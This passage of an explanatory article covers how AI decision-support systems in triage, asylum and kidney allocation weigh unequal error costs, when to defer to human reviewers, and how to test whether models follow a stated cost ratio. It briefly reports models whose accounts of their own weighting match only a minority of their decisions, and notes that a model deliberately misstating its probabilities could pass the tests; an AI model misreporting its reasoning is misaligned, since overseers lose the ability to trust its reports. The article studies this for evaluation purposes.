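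Untrained models that gave short answers correctly identified what information was missing, or that none was, in 11% to 43% of cases. Always answering that the information was complete would have scored 50%. After short-answer training, the smallest Gemma model scored 85%, and the other five models scored at least 93%.

The same models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the complete cases. The researchers therefore combined two models. One checked whether any cost was missing, and the other, trained with written reasoning, decided the complete cases. This system was the most accurate option for five of the six models, responding correctly in 88% to 99% of all cases. For the smallest Gemma model, it came within two percentage points of the single model trained on short answers.

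Declining to decide suits a system that a developer is still setting up, or one whose users can supply the missing cost ratio. It is less suitable for a patient with chest pain at midnight, who can't be expected to supply one and may come to harm while waiting for an answer. The triage study recommends that a system without a stated ratio either ask for one or use a clearly stated default that favours safety, and the default is the better choice for a public triage service.

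### Choosing among the three methods

| Method | How to change the ratio | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the ratio in the prompt | Edit the prompt | Works with any model and can guide a whole conversation | Some models respond only partly or barely at all |
| Apply an external threshold | Change one number in the software | Applies the threshold exactly and is easy to audit | Needs reviewed local cases and produces only a yes or a no |
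| Fine-tune the model to apply stated costs | Edit the prompt | Makes small models much more consistent | Transfers poorly to new wordings and preserves wrong probabilities |

The external threshold seems the best starting point for a yes-or-no recommendation with serious consequences, because it keeps the cost ratio separate from the model's estimate of the risk. Its main limitation is that patients also read the model's explanation. If the software recommends the emergency department at a 10% risk while the model writes that an emergency is unlikely, the patient may reasonably stay at home. The model should write its explanation after the software applies the threshold, and be told to explain why even a small risk justifies going.

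A prompt is more practical for open conversation, where the model has to decide what to ask and how urgently to phrase its advice. Fine-tuning makes most sense for small models that an organisation runs itself. A developer could instead train a model on decisions that all use one fixed ratio, but would have to retrain it whenever officials changed the ratio. The methods can also be combined, for example by using a fine-tuned model to supply stable probabilities to an external threshold.

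### What developers' guidelines leave open

Anthropic and OpenAI both address irreversible harm in their published guidelines for model behaviour. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks the model to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be, and how many people it would affect. The company also warns against excessive caution and favours pausing for human confirmation before a potentially destructive action. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models that act on a user's behalf to prefer easily reversed steps and to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the cost of asking a question.

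These are sensible principles, but they don't determine a cost ratio. A triage service that used 5:1 and one that used 100:1 could both say they gave extra weight to severe and irreversible harm. The first would tell a patient with a 5% risk to stay at home, and the second would send the same patient to hospital. In sentencing, where both errors can do permanent harm, a general instruction to avoid irreversible harm doesn't even establish which error is worse.

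Guidance about destructive actions also fits decision support poorly. It is easy to apply when an AI agent is about to delete a database. But advising a patient to wait, or leaving a threat out of an asylum summary, does not look destructive, even though the resulting harm can be just as permanent.

The companies have good reason not to choose one ratio for everyone, since different users may reasonably need different ones. The organisation using the model therefore has to supply its own.

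## Deciding which cases to defer to a person

A threshold turns every probability into a yes or a no, even when both answers are almost equally bad. If a missed emergency counts as 10 units of harm and an unnecessary hospital visit as 1, a patient with a 9% risk of an emergency has an expected harm of about 0.9 whether the system sends them to hospital or tells them to stay at home. A nurse could make a much better decision after ten minutes on the phone with that patient, but the same call would be wasted on someone whose risk is close to zero. The developer therefore needs a rule for when the system should defer, which means passing the case to a person instead of issuing a recommendation.

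### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow's paper on automatic pattern recognition, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under this rule, a system declines to classify an item, for a fixed penalty, if its best guess is not likely enough to be right. The basic rule treats all errors alike, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out, but it is easy to extend so that it penalizes some errors more than others.

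Suppose a review costs c_R, measured in the same units as the two errors, and the reviewer is always right. As before, holding back has an expected cost of p × c_FN and acting has one of (1 − p) × c_FP. The system should defer when the cheaper of the two recommendations still has a higher expected cost than review:

**min(p × c_FN, (1 − p) × c_FP) > c_R**

Solving for *p* gives a band of probabilities:

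**c_R / c_FN < p < 1 − c_R / c_FP**

If the cost ratio is 10:1 and a review costs 0.3 times as much as an unnecessary hospital visit, the system should defer to a person on every patient whose risk is between 0.03 and 0.70.

This band extends only 6 percentage points below the decision threshold of 0.09 but 61 points above it. With a cost ratio of 1:1 and the same review cost, the band would run from 0.30 to 0.70, centered on a threshold of 0.50. Making a miss ten times as bad moves the lower limit from 0.30 to 0.03 and leaves the upper limit at 0.70.

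The system needs 97% confidence to recommend that a patient stay at home without review, but only 70% to recommend that a patient come in. A single confidence threshold would be wrong for at least one of these recommendations. Deferring only the cases nearest 50%, where the model's confidence is lowest, would leave a patient with a 5% risk at home without review.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

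Real reviewers make both kinds of error, and their errors do the same harm as the system's. If a reviewer misses 10% of emergencies and sends in 10% of the patients who don't need to go, the expected cost of review becomes

0.3 + 0.1 × 10p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.9p

Comparing this with 10p for holding back and 1 − p for acting gives a much narrower band, from 0.044 to 0.316. The table also shows two less reliable reviewers.

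| Reviewer | Defer when the risk is |
|---|---|
| Always right | 3% to 70% |
| Misses 10% of emergencies, sends in 10% of other patients | 4.4% to 31.6% |
| Misses 20% of emergencies, sends in 10% of other patients | 4.9% to 20.7% |
| Misses 70% of emergencies, sends in no other patients | Never |

The upper limit falls fastest because a fallible reviewer may send home someone the system would have sent to hospital. For a patient with a 50% risk, sending them straight to hospital has an expected loss of 0.5. Review by the reviewer with a 10% error rate has an expected loss of 0.85, mostly from the chance that the reviewer misses the emergency.

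The last row is plausible. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. Checking a draft is a different task from triage, but the result is a reason not to assume that reviewers catch 90% of errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in routine work to measure how many reviewers catch. A hospital could do the same with invented patients and calculate the band from its own staff's error rates.

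Deferral can also change how people make decisions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. On conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone, but only 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" restored some of the lost accuracy. However, clinicians who saw the message missed needed treatments more often than clinicians working without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. At 10:1, missed treatments are the worse kind of error, so a hospital should measure its reviewers' miss rate on cases they know the system has deferred.

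### Learning to defer

Chow's rule uses one error rate for all cases, but a reviewer may be much better at some than at others. Suppose two callers each have a 20% risk, so sending either to hospital has an expected loss of 0.8. The nurse errs 5% of the time on the first caller's kind of problem and 40% of the time on the second's. Review has an expected loss of 0.44 for the first caller and 1.42 for the second, so the system should defer the first to the nurse and send the second straight to hospital.

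*Learning to defer* is a family of methods that estimate these differences from past cases. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) recount in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in the founding papers, trained the predictive model and the deferral rule together. The model can then concentrate on the cases it will keep. If all errors are equally bad and review is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best guess.

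Many newer methods leave the predictive model unchanged and learn only the deferral rule, which suits an organisation that has bought its model from a vendor. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) studies how to choose among several experts when a few of them are the best choice for most cases. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also chooses what extra information to obtain for the reviewer, since a record that corrects one person's mistake may add nothing new for another. For content moderation by language models, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to estimate whether the first is right, then applies a threshold based on the costs of errors and review.

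The added complexity isn't always worthwhile. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) compares deferral rules for a model that predicts when a river is too warm for salmon. It assigns a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review.

| Policy | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.416 |
| Deferral based on a learned estimate of the model's errors | 0.567 |
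| No deferral, with a threshold that reflects the costs | 0.596 |
| Two adapted learning-to-defer methods | 1.048 and 1.310 |

The learned estimate was slightly better than the model's own confidence at ranking predictions by how likely they were to be wrong. But with these costs, the system must defer any "safe" prediction that has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and Yu and colleagues had only 1,195 days of data to estimate such small risks. The learning-to-defer methods were partial versions that could not retrain the predictive model, so the comparison does not fully test them, but it does suggest that a developer with few past cases should start with good calibration and Chow's rule.

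### Language models that decide when to ask

A language model can also decide when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then let it either act or ask a person. GPT-5-mini asked half the time when its accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. A business that switched from one to the other would greatly change its reviewers' workload, probably unintentionally.

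The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, which means they should ask whenever their accuracy is below 75%. With this instruction and more reasoning, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%, and a small Qwen model's rose from 62% to 79%. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on worked expected-loss calculations raised its share to 100%, even on a subject left out of the training. But when the prompt no longer stated how accurate the prediction was, its share fell to about 84%, because the model used a made-up accuracy in the calculation. Real cases seldom come with a stated accuracy, so the weak point is the model's estimate of its own reliability.

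### Capping missed requests for help

An organisation may prefer to limit how often an AI agent fails to ask for help it needs. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method for this. It defines the *missed-support error* as the share of cases where the agent acted alone, out of all those where help would have materially improved its answer. If help would have improved 100 answers and the agent asked for it in 92 of those cases, the error is 8%. The method keeps this error below a chosen cap while having the agent ask for help as rarely as possible.

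The difficulty is that nobody finds out whether help would have mattered unless the agent asks for it. The method works as follows:

1. It gives each case a score for how likely help is to improve the answer.
2. It asks for help whenever the score is above a threshold.
3. It also asks in a small random share of the cases below the threshold.
4. It uses what it learns from the random requests to adjust the threshold.

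Suppose the agent asks for help in a random 5% of the low-scoring cases, and the help matters in three of them. Help probably mattered in about 60 low-scoring cases altogether, so the agent missed about 57 and should lower its threshold.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error stays near the cap whatever the cases are like, but the guarantee becomes useful only after many cases. At 90% confidence, with random requests in 10% of low-scoring cases, their formula allows the error to exceed the cap by more than 50 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help mattered, and by between 5 and 6 points after 100,000 such cases. In their experiments, the error did settle at the target.

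The experiments covered medical diagnosis, database questions, household robot plans and mathematics, with three older language models. In the medical task, the agent saw a patient's first symptoms and could request further history, examination findings and test results. For all 12 combinations of task and model, using a score learned from experience led to fewer requests than letting the model decide for itself, at the same missed-support error. A score based only on the model's stated confidence was unreliable and sometimes led to more requests.

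The method counts every missed request equally, so failing to prevent an unnecessary hospital visit counts as much as failing to prevent a death. A designer can fix this by counting only the cases in which help would have prevented a miss. The method is harder to apply to asylum cases, where nobody may ever learn whether the reviewer's answer was better.

### Kidneys: decide, defer or deviate

Allocating donated kidneys requires quick decisions, and a wrong choice can waste an organ. In the United States, coordinators offer each kidney from a deceased donor to patients in a fixed order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates as the offers go on. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. Coordinators can offer a kidney out of sequence to place it faster, but this bypasses patients higher on the list.

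In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built a system to predict which kidneys nobody will accept within the first 100 offers. A miss leaves such a kidney in the normal offer sequence, and a false alarm takes an easily placed kidney out of it. They treated a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, so the system flags a kidney when the predicted probability that nobody will accept it within those offers exceeds one in three.

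The system uses two models with rules that a person can read. Each gives a range for the risk instead of a single number, and recommends an action only if the whole range is on one side of the threshold. For one group of kidneys, the first model's range was 21% to 44%, which includes the threshold, so it made no recommendation. The second model's range was 12% to 21%, so it recommended the normal sequence, and the system followed it. The system defers the decision to a person if neither model makes a recommendation or if they recommend opposite actions.

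| Recommendations | Share of 21,574 test kidneys | Accuracy of the system | Accuracy of a more complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agreed | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the first model made one | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the second model made one | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | – | 70.4% |

The system deferred 6.5% of cases and decided the rest. It flagged for faster placement 70.1% of the better-quality kidneys that had been discarded. It would have taken about 17% of the easily placed kidneys out of sequence.

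The table suggests that the system defers too little. It decided cases in which only one model made a recommendation, even though it was right in only 57% to 61% of them. Deferring them too would raise the share of deferred kidneys to about 21%. Whether that would help is unknown, because the more complex model stood in for human reviewers.

*Deviating* means recommending the opposite of what past practice suggests, because old records show what people did, not what they should have done. An AI agent compared the system's 113 rules with medical research. It kept 62, referred 43 to physicians and proposed reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned kidneys with a recent injury, which doctors have often turned down although newer studies suggest that many work well. The agent proposed keeping these kidneys in the normal sequence. But if hospitals go on refusing them, good kidneys could deteriorate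 while the offers continue. The agent also chose the research and the criteria itself, so a physician needs to approve its proposals.

The kidney system and Chow's rule defer for different reasons. If a kidney's risk is known to be almost exactly 40%, the kidney system decides, because a more precise estimate would not change its recommendation. Chow's rule may still defer, because a reviewer might discover which kidneys are among the 40% with bad outcomes. The kidney system's approach makes sense when reviewers have the same information as the model, and Chow's rule makes sense when they can find out more.

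### Shared blind spots and confident errors

A reviewer helps little if they make the same mistakes as the model. For a patient whose risk the model puts at 6%, holding back has an expected loss of 0.60, and review by the reviewer with a 10% error rate has an expected loss of 0.45. But if the reviewer misses half of the emergencies that the model also rates as unlikely, perhaps because both rely on the same typical symptoms, the expected loss with review rises to 0.69, which is worse than holding back without review.

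Adding a second AI model may not solve this. In a test of spotting fake legal evidence, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) measured how much people and AI models tended to be right and wrong on the same images. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between AI models but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. People lose this relative independence if they see only what the model shows them. An asylum caseworker reviewing a claim therefore needs the interview transcript as well as the AI summary.

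Other errors never reach a reviewer because the model is confidently wrong. In the triage conversations in *ELICITED* (2026), most models were at least as confident when they badly underestimated a patient's urgency as when they were right. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made these underestimates, so deferring low-confidence cases would work better with them. The system in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) sent 28% of its cases to review, including about 861 of its 1,425 errors. The other 564 or so went through unchecked.

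A lower limit of 3% catches some confident errors, but not an emergency that the model rates at 1%. The remedy is to review a random sample of the cases the system did not defer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing just the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions down to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 25.

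Without random review, a system that learns only from deferred cases can also become too confident about one kind of case, stop deferring it, and never receive the evidence that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having their system assume the worst plausible accuracy until reviewers have checked enough cases.

### Queues and harmful defaults

When reviewers are busy, each deferred case delays the ones behind it. Saketos and colleagues show that the best rule counts this delay as part of the loss from a review, so the system should defer fewer cases as the queue grows. For example, if a review by a perfect reviewer adds a loss of 0.3 when nobody is waiting, plus 0.1 for each case in the queue, the system should defer a case only when the expected loss from deciding without review exceeds that total.

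| Cases in the queue | Cost of review | Defer when the risk is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 3% to 70% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6% to 40% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 8% to 20% |
| 7 | 1.0 | Never |

A caller with a 5% risk would speak to a nurse on a quiet night, but on a busy night would be told to stay at home without a nurse reviewing the case. This is the best use of the available nurses, but the hospital should record how often it happens, as with a shortage of beds. Queues can also make the reviews worse. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), every extra minute spent checking one case makes others wait longer, so reviewers have a reason to check less carefully when they are busy.

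Deferring a case can also harm the person while they wait. Suppose a patient with an emergency suffers 2 of the 10 units of harm while waiting for a nurse. The penalty for review then rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 2p, where p is the probability of an emergency. Even with a perfect reviewer, the band of risks that should go to review shrinks from 3–70% to about 4–23%. A patient with a 40% risk should now go straight to hospital.

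Donated kidneys deteriorate during a delay. Pollack and colleagues found that about 20% of kidneys were discarded overall, compared with 58% of those still unplaced after 100 offers. Part of the difference is that the leftover kidneys were harder to place from the start, but a reviewer who takes hours may still return a kidney that nobody can use. In asylum cases, deferral is pointless if the person can be removed from the country while the case is in the queue, so the software has to block the removal before it defers the case.

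### Advice that leads people to gather less evidence

Much of the value of review comes from new evidence, such as a further test or a second interview. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, September 2026) proves that accurate advice can make decisions worse by making this evidence seem less worth gathering. The mathematical proof assumes a perfectly rational decision-maker, so the result doesn't depend on people trusting AI too much.

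In their example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient, and treatment affects three kinds of patient differently.

| Type of patient | Share of patients | Value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 10% | +3 |
| Mild illness | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |

Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to investigate before deciding, and the decisions have an average value of 0.364. With an AI tool that identifies severe cases perfectly, the doctor treats those patients, which gives an average value of 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. For everyone else, treatment is now twice as likely to be harmful as helpful, and the possible gain from investigating no longer justifies the effort. The doctor therefore treats none of them, not even the patients with a mild illness who would have benefited. The average value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, but the doctor is better off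 overall because the effort saved is worth more to them than the lost value.

This cannot happen when there are only two possibilities, such as "emergency" and "no emergency". Chen and colleagues prove that advice then never lowers the average quality of decisions, however much worse one error is than the other. This covers the basic problem of misses and false alarms, but "no emergency" often includes several conditions that need different care. In another of their examples, with three serious categories and a routine one, advice drew attention towards the routine category. The loss was under 1%, so the effect may often be small.

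They recommend monitoring whether people still order tests and check records after receiving advice. An organisation could also require certain steps whatever the AI advises. In the treatment example, requiring the doctor to do the same investigation as before would prevent the loss but give up the time the tool saved.

### Should a person review every irreversible decision?

A simple alternative to calculating a band is to have a person approve every irreversible decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, similarly proposes stronger warnings or extra confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse.

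The best argument for deferring by type of decision is that Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities, which an asylum authority doesn't have. Deferring by type also sends the model's confident errors to a person, because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A person can hear the claimant's side and answer for the result, and the law often requires human oversight.

The main argument against this rule is fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity identify fatigue as a central weakness of approving agents' actions one by one, because people who see constant requests begin to approve them without looking. Microsoft argues for sending people only the uncertain or high-impact actions. Hospitals have a similar problem with alerts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji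 and colleagues, 2025) cites a widely used sepsis model that set off alerts for 18% of all inpatients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. The rule also gives little guidance in triage and bail, where both options can do permanent harm, so a person would have to review every case.

In the earlier group of 1,000 asylum claimants, the results of human review depend heavily on reviewer fatigue. Without review, the 10:1 rule removed 600 people with a 2% risk and 250 with an 8% risk, and 32 of these 850 removals were wrong.

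| Policy | Wrongful removals if reviewers miss 10% of people at risk | If they miss 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 850 | 3 | 22 |
| Review only the 250 at 8% | 14 | 26 |

Reviewing everyone is always safer if the officers stay equally careful. But if reviewing all 850 tires them so much that they miss 70% of the people at risk, while reviewing 250 would let them miss only 10% of those at risk whom they review, the smaller caseload leads to 14 wrongful removals instead of 22. Reviewing everyone is better only if the officers still catch at least 56% of the people at risk.

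Reviewing every removal is easier to justify in asylum cases, because claimants can usually wait safely. The authority can therefore limit each officer's caseload, even if the queue grows. A triage line cannot let its queue grow, so it has to send its highest-risk callers straight to hospital and reserve its nurses for the callers in the band.

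## Testing before deployment whether a model follows the ratio

A hospital can write a harm ratio of 10:1 into a prompt, and the model may still act on 3:1. Before deployment, the developer should therefore estimate the ratio the model actually applies and check that it changes correctly when the instructions change. Tools that only summarise or search have no threshold to estimate, so the developer should instead count the errors that could change a decision.

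### Step one: estimate the implied cost ratio

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, and the same approach works for a language model. Yamin and colleagues used it in the triage study. It requires only the model's answers:

1. Collect cases like those the system will handle, with plenty near the intended threshold.
2. Give the model each case and ask only for the probability that the patient needs emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions.
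3. In a separate conversation, give it the same case with the exact prompt it will have in service, and ask for a decision.
4. Fit a curve for the chance of a "yes" at each stated probability, and find the break-even probability *t*, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely.
5. Convert the break-even probability into a ratio: **implied cost ratio = (1 − t) / t**

Suppose the hospital's prompt states 10:1, and the developer tests 100 patients at each of five stated probabilities.

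| Probability the model states | Share of patients it sends to hospital |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 15% | 12% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 35% | 88% |
| 45% | 98% |

The break-even probability is 0.25, so the implied ratio is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3:1. A model that followed the prompt would have sent in nearly everyone at 15%.

The harm depends on how many callers have a risk between the two thresholds, 9.1% and 25%. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 do, with an average risk of 15%. If the model keeps them all at home, it misses 15 emergencies and avoids 85 unnecessary visits. At the hospital's ratio of 10:1, the missed emergencies count as 150 units of harm, against 85 for the visits avoided. If only five callers in 1,000 had risks in that range, the gap between 10:1 and 3:1 would hardly matter.

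The implied ratio is calculated from the model's decisions and its own probability estimates, which may be wrong. If only 9% of the patients it gives a 25% chance of an emergency actually have one, the model is in practice sending people in at the level of risk the hospital intended. The developer should check calibration around the break-even point before correcting the ratio.

### Why only the ratio is recoverable

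The usual curve for this purpose assumes that a model is more likely to act the more it would save, in expected cost, by acting instead of holding back:

**log-odds of acting = p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP**

In the example, the curve that fits best has c_FP = 5 and c_FN = 15. The unit of these values is the amount of randomness in the model's choices, so they are not absolute amounts of harm. A model with the same priorities but half the randomness would switch from "no" to "yes" more sharply, and the fit would give 10 and 30. The ratio is 3:1 in both cases. The test can therefore show that the model gives a missed emergency three times the weight of an unnecessary visit, but not how much weight it gives a missed emergency in absolute terms. The ratio is enough here because the threshold depends only on it.

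If the model can also defer, the same fit shows how it weighs a deferral against a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues estimated this in a study of medical diagnosis for GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. With a plain prompt, models sometimes deferred almost every case, as if a deferral did almost no harm. When the researchers added a probability to the prompt, the models became much more decisive, even when the model itself had given that probability earlier. A developer who tests one prompt and deploys a slightly different one may therefore have measured the wrong ratio.

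### How uncertain the estimate is

To measure the uncertainty, the developer draws a new set of cases at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. The developer repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting ratios give an interval. For the 500 patients in the example, the interval would run from about 2.8:1 to 3.2:1. With ten patients at each probability, it would run from about 2.4:1 to 3.9:1, which still rules out 10:1.

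Test sets often contain many versions of the same patient, with a different age or an added comment from a friend. Treating these versions as separate patients makes the confidence interval too narrow, so the developer should resample whole patients, keeping all versions of each patient together.

High ratios are harder to estimate. A break-even probability somewhere between 1% and 3% could mean any ratio from 99:1 to 32:1. Gaps in the test set cause a similar problem. If the model outputs "no" for everyone below 10% and "yes" for everyone above 60%, and the test set has no cases in between, the model's ratio could be anything from 9:1 to 1:1.5.

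Random errors in the stated probabilities matter less. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical implied ratio changed by no more than 2.5%.

### When no single ratio fits

The developer should also measure what share of the model's decisions match the rule "act whenever the stated probability is above the break-even point". In the triage study, the share was generally between 80% and 100%. In the diagnosis study, which used older models and gave them no ratio, it ranged from 61% for Llama 4 Scout to 82% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

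A high share can be misleading if the test set is too easy. If 90% of the cases have stated probabilities below 5% or above 90%, almost any threshold will match the decisions in those cases.

A low share has several possible causes, which need different responses. The model may be answering close calls more or less at random, which the developer can check by asking the same question several times. It may also apply different ratios to different people. If it used 10:1 for men and 3:1 for women, a single fit would give a figure between the two that described neither group. Estimating the ratio separately for each group would reveal the difference, and a hospital should not deploy the model until the developer has fixed it.

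The model may also not base its decision on the probability it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) develops two tests for this.

One test checks whether the stated probability contains all the information behind the decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% probability of illness, and 20 of them are ill. It refers 40 patients, of whom 14 are ill (35%), and does not refer the other 60, of whom 6 are ill (10%). The decisions separate ill patients from the rest better than the probabilities do, so they must reflect information that the stated 20% leaves out. The other test checks whether the model chooses the more protective action more often as its stated probability rises.

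The researchers ran both tests on the diagnosis study's four model configurations, using four medical datasets. All 16 combinations failed the first test, though often by a small margin. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed, and the other six fell in between.

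For the stronger models, these results support estimating a ratio from stated probabilities, as long as the developer repeats the tests on the model in question. A model that deliberately misstates its probabilities could still pass, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge.

Asking a model what ratio it uses is much less reliable than the test. In the diagnosis study, the models' descriptions of their own weighting matched only 24% to 58% of their decisions and often overstated how heavily they weighted misses. A vendor's assurance based on such a description, such as "a 10:1 priority on safety", therefore can't replace the test.

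### Step two: vary the ratio and the wording

A model can also match the right ratio by chance. If it acts on about 10:1 whatever the prompt says, it will pass a test at 10:1, and the hospital will discover the problem only when it changes the ratio. The developer should therefore repeat step one at several ratios, including some that treat false alarms as the worse error.

Yamin and colleagues measure how far an instruction moves a model from its default towards the stated ratio:

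**progress = log(new ratio / default ratio) / log(stated ratio / default ratio)**

A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the model reached the stated ratio exactly. If the model in the example acts on 2:1 without instructions and 3:1 when the prompt states 10:1, its score is log 1.5 / log 5, or 0.25. The researchers count 0.8 to 1.2 as roughly on target, which here would mean acting on a ratio between about 7:1 and 14:1. Of their four model configurations, GPT-5 with high reasoning was on target most often, but its ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot.

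### The mirror and coherence tests

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) varied the ratio and the wording together in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They gave four models the records of 768 women, each with eight details such as age, blood glucose and body mass index, and asked the models to classify each woman's risk of developing diabetes as high or low. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion.

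Each prompt stated one of 11 ratios, from 20:1 through 1:1 to 1:20, in one of three wordings. One compared "the cost of a false negative" with that of a false positive, another said how many times "as costly" it was to miss a patient as to flag one unnecessarily, and the third said how many times "more serious" a missed diagnosis was than an unnecessary alert. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer, so they could detect a shift towards "high" even when the answer stayed the same.

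Their *mirror test* checks whether the model responds to which error is worse. The model should move towards "high" when a miss goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and towards "low" when a false alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a miss. It passes if most patients move the right way in both cases. A model that only reacts to the number 20 will move the same way both times and fail.

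The mirror test uses only two ratios in each direction, so a model could pass it and still respond erratically at the ratios between them. The *coherence test* uses all five ratios in each direction and checks whether the model's answers for each patient follow the right order.

| Model | Wording | Moved correctly when a miss got worse | Moved correctly when a false alarm got worse | In the right order in both directions |
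|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | "Cost" | 99.9% | 78.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama 70B | "As costly" | 62.4% | 48.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 70B | "More serious" | 19.8% | 97.0% | 37.8% |
| Qwen 32B | "Cost" | 94.4% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 32B | "As costly" | 74.1% | 22.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen 32B | "More serious" | 0.3% | 37.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 8B | "Cost" | 88.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 7B | "Cost" | 90.9% | 10.7% | 6.0% |

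Of the 12 combinations of model and wording, only the two larger models with the "cost" wording passed both tests. With that wording, the smaller models usually moved towards "high" when the number grew, whichever error it described. When the prompt described a missed diagnosis as 20 times more serious instead of twice as serious, Qwen 32B moved towards "high" for only 2 of the 768 patients.

The result also depends on which ratios the test compares. When the researchers compared 10 with 2 instead of 20 with 2, Llama 70B passed the mirror test in all three wordings, though barely in one of them. A developer should therefore test the ratio the system will use and any others that officials might later choose.

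Neither test measures how much the model's ratio changes. A model whose ratio moved only from 2:1 to 2.1:1 when the prompt's ratio went from 2:1 to 20:1 could pass both, so they can supplement step one but not replace it. They are also harder to run on a commercial model that returns only a yes or a no, because most patients are too far from the threshold for their answers to change. The developer then needs more borderline cases or several answers for each one.

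### Information that the answer does not use

Liu and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. They used *probes*, simple rules for estimating one piece of information from those numbers.

The probes ranked patients by their real risk about as well as standard statistical models do on these data. They could also identify which error the prompt had described as worse from every model's activations, although in the early layers this partly reflected differences in the prompts' wording. The activations therefore contained both pieces of information, even in the small models that failed every test.

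When the stated number grew, Llama 70B's activations changed in much the same way whether the number applied to misses or to false alarms, although correct use of the ratio should have produced opposite changes. The similarity fits the behaviour of the models that reacted mainly to the size of the number. This explanation is tentative because probes can't show what causes an answer, but it is fairly clear that a model's ability to repeat the ratio correctly is not evidence that it applies it.

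All four models date from 2024, are small by current standards and answered in one word without written reasoning. Several newer models in the triage study followed stated ratios closely, so these results probably don't apply to the best current systems. The results are more relevant to an organisation that runs a small model on its own computers.

Models are still sensitive to wording. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of text. Reasonable rewordings of one rule for prioritising customer requests changed the strongest model's accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. That model was also underconfident that harmless emails were harmless. When the researchers treated a missed phishing email as 20 times as bad as a false alarm and applied the resulting 4.8% threshold to the model's probabilities, it flagged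 498 of 500 emails, about half of which were genuine. Although the threshold was correct for that ratio, it made the filter useless. Only a test that combined the wording, the probabilities and the ratio would have shown this in advance.

### Step three: tools with no threshold

The UK Home Office's asylum summaries contain no recommendation, so they have no break-even probability. The most serious errors are omissions, such as leaving out a threat or an arrest. An overall error rate is not very informative because it also counts errors that usually do no harm, such as a misspelled town.

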